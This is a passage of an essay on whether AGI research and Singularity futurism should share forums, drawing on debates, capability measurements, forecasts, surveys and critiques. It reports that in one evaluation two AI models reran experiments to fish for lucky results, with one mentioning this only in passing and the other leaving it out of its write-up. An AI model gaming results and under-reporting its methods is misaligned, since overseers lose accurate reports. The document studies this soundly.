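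The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right vision years before nearly everyone else and was building tools for making tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

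Yudkowsky's answer was partly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its own structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse makes a programmer a little faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

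Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly disagreeing about *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Hanson's history suggests that *k* is below 1 for a small group working alone, since most of what it needs comes from outside. Yudkowsky thought a mind that redesigned itself would be an exception. Neither could settle the matter by measuring such a mind, because none existed.

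Hanson's argument was about tools in general, so it would also apply to technologies other than AI and required no knowledge of how an AI works. Yudkowsky's reply did require some, because it depended on what a system could change about itself. A moderator could therefore have assigned the debate to either of Goertzel's lists, depending on whose post they read first.

### The same question, measured

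By 2026 researchers could test parts of the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI) and reports the result, so models get no credit for programming skill. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

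Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same budget and the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the best human attempt takes 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

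That acceleration is in how quickly models reach a given result. Final scores alone show no clear acceleration, and relative to the experts' scores they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop is not statistically significant, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts, so the comparison may understate the model's ability.

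None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The humans' submissions contained none either, which makes the result less damning. Most of the experts also combined known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, directly tested whether AI models can invent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a new method for the later stages of training a model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for it slowing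 training. Fable's method didn't help.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make a useless method look good. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a related weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Their strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that.

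Epoch has reported on only one human invention so far, and it may have been unusually hard to match. The group also tried two newer models that had probably read about the method during training, but even they did not fully reproduce its gains. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations in this area cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. TasteVal fits that description better than Epoch's test does, and the models did much better on it.

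Training provides a third kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss is *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*, where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

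*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. The ratio depends on how you fit the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

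The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is what you would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw pointed out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human work had piled up and then appeared in the data all at once. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which slightly weakens an explanation specific to OpenAI. But Anthropic's loss had also kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as gw's explanation would predict.

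The loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training had greatly improved OpenAI's models in that time. He also warned that the sample of code was small. Techkoll reports that two general indexes of model capability show no matching break in early 2026.

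Companies' own estimates of how much AI helps their researchers are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold in one survey and about twofold in another, both with strong warnings. Anthropic said its Mythos model had increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but code is only one part of research. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argued that on standard economic assumptions this increase still implies that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive.

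None of these figures is *k*. If AI makes research 2.3 times as efficient but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows down. The figures also have little bearing on whether one team could leave everyone else behind, the question Hanson cared about most. He had listed information leaks between competitors among the things that keep a winner's lead small. Pachocki published the loss data even though he admitted it would give OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

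Even so, the measurements have made part of the question more technical. Designing TasteVal requires knowing how models are trained and how agents run experiments, and a company can use the results to decide what to automate and what to monitor. The results are specific to AI and would not apply to another technology, such as nanotechnology.

### When will AGI arrive?

People who forecast AGI usually start from technical trends, so a small change in a measurement can greatly change the predicted date. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a model of how AI might automate its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's getting better at choosing experiments is enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51% to 88%. They called these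 results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they had to assume that a trend measured on one chip also holds for the much larger experiments at leading companies.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark trends carry over to real work. METR estimates the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human would need. At 80% success, Naam found that task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Even gaps this large don't necessarily delay a forecast by much. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap takes about 20 months to close. Naam also found that the gap has been growing, which is more worrying for the forecasters.

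Forecasts can depend on economics even when the technical trend is clear. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as a forecast for AI that could do every job better *and more cheaply* than humans. Suppose the first system able to do a job costs $5,000 an hour and a human costs $100. If the price of that ability halves each year, the machine becomes cheaper than the human after about 5.6 years, or after about 1.7 years if the price falls by 90% a year. A forecaster could know exactly when the first system would work and still be wrong about the survey question by several years.

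Price is no longer the obstacle in some kinds of work. An average TasteVal attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The researchers in 2023 were also too cautious about some technical milestones. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, but agents in TasteVal already fine-tune models routinely.

The date also depends on what companies and governments decide. Pachocki published his data because he wanted AI companies to agree that none would train past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among those with the same loss, capability still improved about half as fast as at the open frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov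 says is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. AGI that was four years away would then be eight. Forecasters would therefore have to guess whether rival companies will keep an agreement, and knowing about neural networks doesn't help much with that.

A forecast therefore gets a mixed result on all three tests. You need to know about a system's design to judge whether a trend will continue, but not to estimate future investment or the chance of regulation. Builders can use a predicted date to plan their safety work, though most can't do much to change it. Extrapolating a trend works the same way for chips or solar panels, but a doubling time of three months applies only to AI. A strict moderator could ask people to post the trend on one list and the economics on another, but readers would then have to reassemble the forecast themselves.

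### Definitions that depend on the economy

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea of defining AGI by the work it can do is older. Gubrud's 1997 definition referred to industrial and military operations, and Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions.

Such a definition gives engineers a goal they can recognise without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. It also makes the goal depend on prices. Suppose machines can do work that accounts for 60% of all wages, so they can do most economically valuable work. Employers adopt them, and the price of that work falls by 90%. For every $100 people used to pay for work, they now pay $6 for what machines can do and $40 for the rest, so machines now do 13% of the work by value. The system was an AGI before employers adopted it and no longer is,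 although it can still do everything it could do before.

You could fix this by using the prices of a particular year, as economists do when they compare output over time. But that would ignore jobs invented later, and someone would have to choose the year.

Companies sometimes have a financial stake in how AGI is defined. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A less capable system that was marketed well might meet that standard before a more capable one that its makers gave away.

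It is also hard to say when a machine has outperformed a human at a job. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. Researchers can simplify the question by focusing on one occupation. Epoch AI divided AI research itself into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Economists have long used task lists like this to study jobs, but this one also describes fairly well what an engineer would need to build.

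The charter's definition gets a no on the first test and a yes on the other two. An economist could check whether a system meets the definition without knowing anything about its design. A builder can aim for it, and apart from the word "systems", it would fit a workforce of brain emulations just as well.

Researchers can define AGI without referring to economic value. Hendrycks's team, for example, scored models on ten cognitive domains. But if an AGI mailing list allowed only definitions like that, an engineer at OpenAI could not use it to discuss whether the company had reached its own goal, which it defines in economic terms.

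### Would a rule about method work better?

A rule based on subject doesn't work for friendly AI or recursive self-improvement, because people can discuss either one as engineering or as history. Forecasts are less of a problem, since a moderator could at least separate a forecast's parts. Economic definitions of AGI are worse, because they change what the rule covers. If AGI means a system that can do most economically valuable work, an "AGI only" rule lets in a large part of economics.

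A rule based on method would require a post to offer a design, a derivation or some data. It would allow Wilson's argument about compounding uncertainty, because anyone can write it down and check it, and it would allow TasteVal. It would exclude a post that expressed only a feeling of certainty that AI was about to take off. In a post for Epoch AI about the intelligence explosion, Ho and Whitfill in effect argue for such a rule. They say the debate depends on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

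But people often have to argue loosely about a question before anyone can see how to test it. The rule would have excluded most of Hanson's posts in 2008, yet his question about UberTool is close to what researchers are now trying to measure. It would also have excluded Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which contained neither an experiment nor a design, unless the moderator interpreted "derivation" broadly.

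A rule based on method would also admit too much. An epidemiologist with a careful model of an engineered virus would satisfy it, and so would an economist with good data on unemployment. An AGI list would still need some limit on subject. People also have to choose whether to define AGI by wages, profits or cognitive tests, and no experiment can settle that choice.

Another difficulty is that people need context to interpret data. The best objection to reading the fall in OpenAI's loss as a sign that AI was speeding up research came from gw, who cited the company's recent history and a remark by its president. A moderator who applied the rule to every message would have to delete that reply and leave the graph unchallenged.

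The rule would probably work better if it applied only to the message that starts a thread. Cotra and colleagues could then begin with their two fitted lines, and gw could answer with what Brockman said about two years of research.

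## Arguments for keeping the two apart

Separating AGI from the Singularity will put some discussions in the wrong place, as happened with Friendly AI on Goertzel's lists, but moderators could reasonably accept that if mixing the subjects did enough harm. Forum founders complained that open-ended futurism crowded out technical work. AGI researchers worried about their standing with colleagues and funders. More recently, critics of AI companies have argued that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

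### Focus

The argument about focus assumes that speculation will take over an open forum unless someone stops it. This is plausible because anyone can have an opinion on whether machines will seize power, but few people can say anything useful about a learning algorithm. Founders thought they had seen something like it. Hanson found that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly, and Yudkowsky decided in 2009 that Overcoming Bias had spent too much time on the topic. The organiser of the 2014 Friendly AI group feared that technical posts on LessWrong would get lost.

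Hanson, Yudkowsky and the 2014 organiser were all explaining why people needed somewhere new to talk, so they had a reason to dwell on the faults of the old places, and they offered impressions instead of counting posts. Their complaints also differed. Hanson wanted more depth, and Yudkowsky wanted a place to discuss rationality, not engineering. Only the 2014 organiser was trying to protect technical work, and LessWrong had little of it. Speculation may have driven that work out, or perhaps few members could do it in the first place.

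The argument also requires that speculation does real harm to technical people. A reader can delete a message after a glance at the subject line, so even a few hundred unwanted messages may take only a few minutes a week. The harm is much greater if some people leave and their departure makes the forum worse for those who remain. Suppose 100 people each post once a week, 40 of them on technical subjects and 60 on the future in general. Ten of the technical people will stay only if at least half the posts are technical, ten more need 35%, another ten need 30%, and the last ten will stay regardless. The share starts at 40%, so the first ten leave. That leaves 30 technical posts out of 90, or 33%, so the next ten leave too. The share falls to 25%, ten more leave, and the forum ends up with ten technical posts out of 70. If a rule had moved half the speculation elsewhere at the start, 40 of the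 remaining 70 posts would have been technical, or 57%, and all 40 technical people would have stayed.

In this example, even a topic rule that misses some off-topic posts makes a large difference, but only if every technical post is worth reading. If half of them are nonsense, good technical posts make up only 20 of the 70 posts left under the rule, or 29%, and anyone who insists on 30% will still leave.

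A LessWrong visitor to Goertzel's AGI list was dismayed by on-topic posts about how neurons connect and what an AGI would need to learn. That was one hostile reader's impression, and subscribers could also get expert answers there, as when Grossberg explained his network. Still, organisers who wanted reliably good work selected people or papers as well as subjects, as the Alignment Forum did with its members and AGI-08 with its submissions. The same methods work for the wider questions, and the reviewers of AGI Impacts were far stricter than those of AGI-08.

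Futurism might also distort research well beyond a single mailing list. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people for a report in 2025. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reports that 74% of respondents thought hype was driving research, and that 90% thought the gap between public perceptions of AI and reality was hindering research. Many researchers therefore seem to think that excitement can pull them off course. But much of that excitement comes from product launches and newspapers, which separate mailing lists would not affect.

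### Standing

Goertzel had met many researchers who hid their interest in AGI. He warned Muehlhauser that anyone founding such a field had to accept that people, including some they respected, would call them foolish.

However, these researchers were ashamed of AGI itself, and would have had reason to be even if nobody had mentioned the Singularity. AAAI (2025) attributes this shame to AI's "winters", the periods of disillusionment that followed when researchers promised too much. Before deep learning succeeded, many people in machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and emphasised the statistics in their work. Goertzel's account shows that the stigma was real, but not how much the Singularity added to it.

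More direct evidence comes from a panel that AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. After months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They treated Kurzweil's hopes as the utopian counterpart of the fears in popular robot novels and films. The group that had considered these ideas suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to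 problems people could act on sooner. Other panelists discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, and who is liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen harm.

Horvitz and Selman thought that the biologists of 1975 had faced a real emergency, whereas AI researchers openly said their own field's progress was somewhat disappointing. Some panellists believed that only non-experts felt any urgency, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film with the same title. This looks like boundary-work, but the panel was willing to discuss the subject. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish several kinds and work out how likely each was. The chairs also passed on a suggestion that scientists explain why they felt so comfortable, but the chairs did not give the reasons themselves.

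Anyone considering using the word "Singularity" in a grant application in 2009 could have taken this as a warning. The word was not completely taboo, since *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) was republished in an academic book called *Singularity Hypotheses*. It is also unclear how much a separate name would have helped AGI researchers. The panellists were as sceptical of an intelligence explosion as of the Singularity, and many people at the AGI conferences expected something close to such an explosion.

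Goertzel believed that the conferences had reduced the stigma. He told Muehlhauser that he had used the added legitimacy they gave the pursuit of AGI to publish a paper in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's periodical, with co-authors who included people from IBM and some prestigious figures from an older school of AI. The conference organisers could also advertise in the magazine and send postcards to AAAI's members. AAAI was therefore willing to deal with AGI as a research subject even though its panel had been so sceptical of the Singularity, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument for separation is right. But Goertzel admitted that nobody can know how the field would have developed without him. He also had not separated the subjects very thoroughly, since he held special sessions on futurology at the conferences and remained vice chairman of Humanity+. Good papers and well-known co-authors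 may have won people over regardless of his involvement in futurology.

Some critics would have objected to AGI under any name. Around 2011 Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who devised the idea of smart contracts, called the Singularity incoherent and basically religious. He accepted that computers help people design better computers, but pointed out that curves which look exponential flatten when they meet physical limits. Even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light could not sustain exponential growth forever, because its resources would grow only with the cube of time. He was also unimpressed by the idea of an unpredictable future, since nobody can predict the stock market either.

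Szabo was right that growth has limits, but it can go very far before reaching them, and an intelligence explosion that stopped after making research ten times as fast would still transform the world. His other main argument was against AGI itself. Computers had taken over arithmetic, accounting and typesetting one task at a time, and he expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the marketplace. In his view, a researcher who rejected the Singularity but still believed in AGI would still have been mistaken. His forecast has held up poorly, because a single general-purpose language model now writes software, translates and drafts contracts, tasks for which people used to buy separate programs. He did think the Singularity had one practical use, in marketing AI research to investors who like high-risk, high-reward bets.

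### The investor at the Summit

One such investor, Peter Thiel, had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000 by October 2009, according to Forbes (2009). In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who was founding DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI. According to a magazine profile also carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), he stalled just before the word "AGI", as though he had only then realised he was stating his ambition aloud.

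Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, according to the 2019 profile in 1843 magazine. The profile says the lecture was an "alibi" and that he needed a minute with Thiel, who funded the event and believed in AGI even more fervently than he did. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports that Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, used his time with Thiel at a party in Thiel's home to talk about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which nominally have the same value. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on existential risk, invested later. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of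 the company.

If Hassabis had avoided the Summit to protect his reputation, he might have missed Thiel as an investor. The stigma may even have helped him. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012, Thiel had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

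The argument about standing therefore works better for some people than for others. An entrepreneur may need only one bold backer and can live with the contempt of most professors, but a PhD student who needs references and a job can't. DeepMind is also a single case, and magazines don't usually profile people who looked for funding at a Summit and didn't get it.

### How far the stigma has fallen

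Selman was franker about the mood at Asilomar in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides. Warnings about AI had come from outside the field, and the panellists had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He thought this was mainly because machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had written reasoning and planning programs on the assumption that other systems would handle sight and hearing, and now such systems existed. He also mentioned unprecedented commercial interest. He did not credit the change to any effort to keep AI research apart from futurism.

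In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked some of the 2,778 respondents about the intelligence explosion. They asked how likely it was to be broadly correct that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median of 299 answers was 41–60%. The median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but an 80% chance within thirty years.

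At least half of these researchers thought the argument had a 41% chance or better of being right, whereas the 2009 panel had been sceptical overall. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the panellists were senior people who had discussed the matter for months, while Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at six leading venues in the previous year and heard back from 15%. The median answer was already in the same band in 2016 and 2022, so ChatGPT did not create this belief. Many researchers probably took the idea seriously for years before it became normal to talk about it publicly.

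The survey doesn't measure stigma, since respondents could answer without telling a colleague or using the word "Singularity". But the answers to another of its questions suggest that some stigma remains. When asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

AAAI has changed more visibly. Seven members of its 2025 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, had also served on the earlier one. This time AGI got its own chapter, with contributions from Peter Norvig, who had doubted at the 2007 Summit that progress was accelerating. In the chapter on ethics and safety, the panel explained that AI researchers had learned from the AI winters not to speculate about the future, and had left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. The panel no longer considered some of those ideas futuristic, and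 it set out the argument that machines more capable than people might pursue the wrong goals and be impossible to stop. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) records that panel members began their series of public video discussions about the report with AGI.

AAAI's survey included questions that a strict moderator would have sent to a Singularity list. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% of respondents wanted public control of any AGI that a private company built, and 70% opposed pausing research. Given the choice, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

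*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers in interviews how automated AI research would change the pace of progress, and whether they had read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. It defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until its capabilities grow "beyond our comprehension". This definition combines Good's mechanism with Vinge's limit on foresight, whereas Grace and colleagues had asked only about a tenfold acceleration. Some of the 2009 panellists had wanted a better definition, and researchers evidently still don't share one.

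Comparisons with religion have survived too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article about critics who thought that claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". By then the discussion was about human extinction, and the word "Singularity" had largely dropped out.

### Attention

A week before that article, *Nature*'s editors had urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Their complaint justifies separating AGI from the Singularity only if talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms or leads institutions to neglect them, and only if moving that talk elsewhere would help.

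Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject of the news would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their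 impact would be.

The table shows the effect of the headlines about catastrophe, in points on each scale. The figures in brackets are p-values corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
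| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, and also raised most of their estimates of immediate harm. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so that study alone would have given reason to suspect some distraction. But the effect did not recur in Hoes and Gilardi's larger Study 3. The uncorrected p-value there, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one but not a small fall. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and immediate harm more likely.

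This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or disinformation. But people can raise one rating without lowering another. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but can't spend the same working hour on both. Participants in the earlier studies also ranked impacts, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main test of distraction on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines, not of years of news coverage.

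The participants were members of the public on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They were not choosing a research topic or drafting a law. Legislators have limited time for AI and hear from lobbyists, and researchers may have to follow whatever funders want. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

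*Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions of catastrophe in the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

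Critics also say that talk of extinction brings more hype and investment to AI, which then draws attention away from the harm it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step in this argument. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment need not mean less concern about present harms. Executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract lawmakers, but they also worry about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

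The case for distraction is probably strongest about money. In AAAI's 2025 survey, 58% of those who answered the question were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics, and a grant for work on superintelligence can't also pay for a study of facial recognition. But you would have to show that the same funder would otherwise have paid for that study. Many of the Singularity Institute's donors gave because they cared about superintelligence, and might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

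AI researchers as a group seem to worry about both kinds of harm. Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. In the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Like the ratings in the experiments, these answers are limited because respondents didn't have to divide a budget between the two kinds of harm.

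Even if the distraction is real, a separate list only moves the talk of catastrophe somewhere else. Journalists could quote a post from Goertzel's Singularity list as easily as one from his AGI list. AAAI's panel thought that an "artificial schism" between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with future ones would do little for either, and 56% of respondents wanted the two communities to coordinate more. (That is a majority of a small group. The decimals in the published percentages suggest that about 160 people answered the question.)

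### Critics who reject AGI as well

Some people who want more attention for present harms would like researchers to give up AGI too. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad overall goal for the field and describe six "traps" that they think this goal makes worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers talk as though they agree on what AGI is, which hides their disagreement about what to build. Vague goals also encourage poor science, because it is hard to say what result would count against a claim about AGI. Money or luck may determine which goal wins, and they cite OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Researchers can also use "generality" to put off deciding what a system is for. The paper lists eight meanings of the word in machine learning, from the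 variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. It adds that the people who would have to live with AGI, and the experts it is supposed to replace, have little say in these decisions.

The trap that bears most directly on separation is what they call "presuming value-neutrality", or treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. One of their examples is the "universal intelligence" of Legg and Hutter, which is as mathematical as anything in AGI research. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent *π* as

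Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so doing well in simple environments counts most. The formula doesn't mention people, but someone chose to weight environments by their simplicity and could instead have weighted them by how much human lives depend on them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, because defining either involves a judgement about what is desirable.

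A moderator who allowed the formula on an AGI list but sent the question of what is worth building to another list would fall into this trap. Separating AGI from the Singularity therefore wouldn't answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection, and could strengthen it.

They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough. They agree that a proposal by Morris and colleagues to set out levels of AGI, much like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, might avoid some of the traps, and they concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the others. But they want the field to have many specific goals instead of one. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" now carry so many associations that people with an interest in AI can project utopia or doom onto them and use either to ask for more power and money. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute,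 similarly holds that people who promote AI and people who warn of extinction both support the belief in a machine with supreme capabilities.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less convincing about what should replace AGI. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but people disagree about that at least as much as about AGI, and it is harder to test. Their preference for specific goals is easier to defend, because a team trying to detect tumours in scans can tell whether it has succeeded. Specific goals would also lead to different forums. One about medical scans would bring engineers together with doctors and patients, and they could discuss in the same thread how a system works and what it does to people.

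## Arguments against keeping the two apart

Most arguments against separating AGI from the Singularity start from the observation that a shared forum is useful when its members know different things. People who build general intelligence may know little about its dangers, and people who study the dangers may know little about how anyone would build it. Some critics add that the two groups share more beliefs than they admit, and that separate forums make those beliefs harder to notice.

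### Builders who haven't heard the arguments

A forum that sends talk of risk elsewhere may make accidents more likely, because programmers can't allow for dangers they haven't heard about. For example, a programmer might have to choose whether a powerful system will only answer questions or will also act on its own answers. A system that acts can do damage before anyone has read the answer, but a programmer who discusses AGI only with other engineers may never hear about that danger.

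It is hard to deny that design affects safety. It is less clear that engineers don't know about the risks, or that separate forums are the reason. In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn says that the institute's most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of Friendly AI. He says that, judging from his own conversations, AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He also repeats a remark by Moshe Looks, whom he describes as the lead AGI developer at Google, that developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it is annoying to admit he is right.

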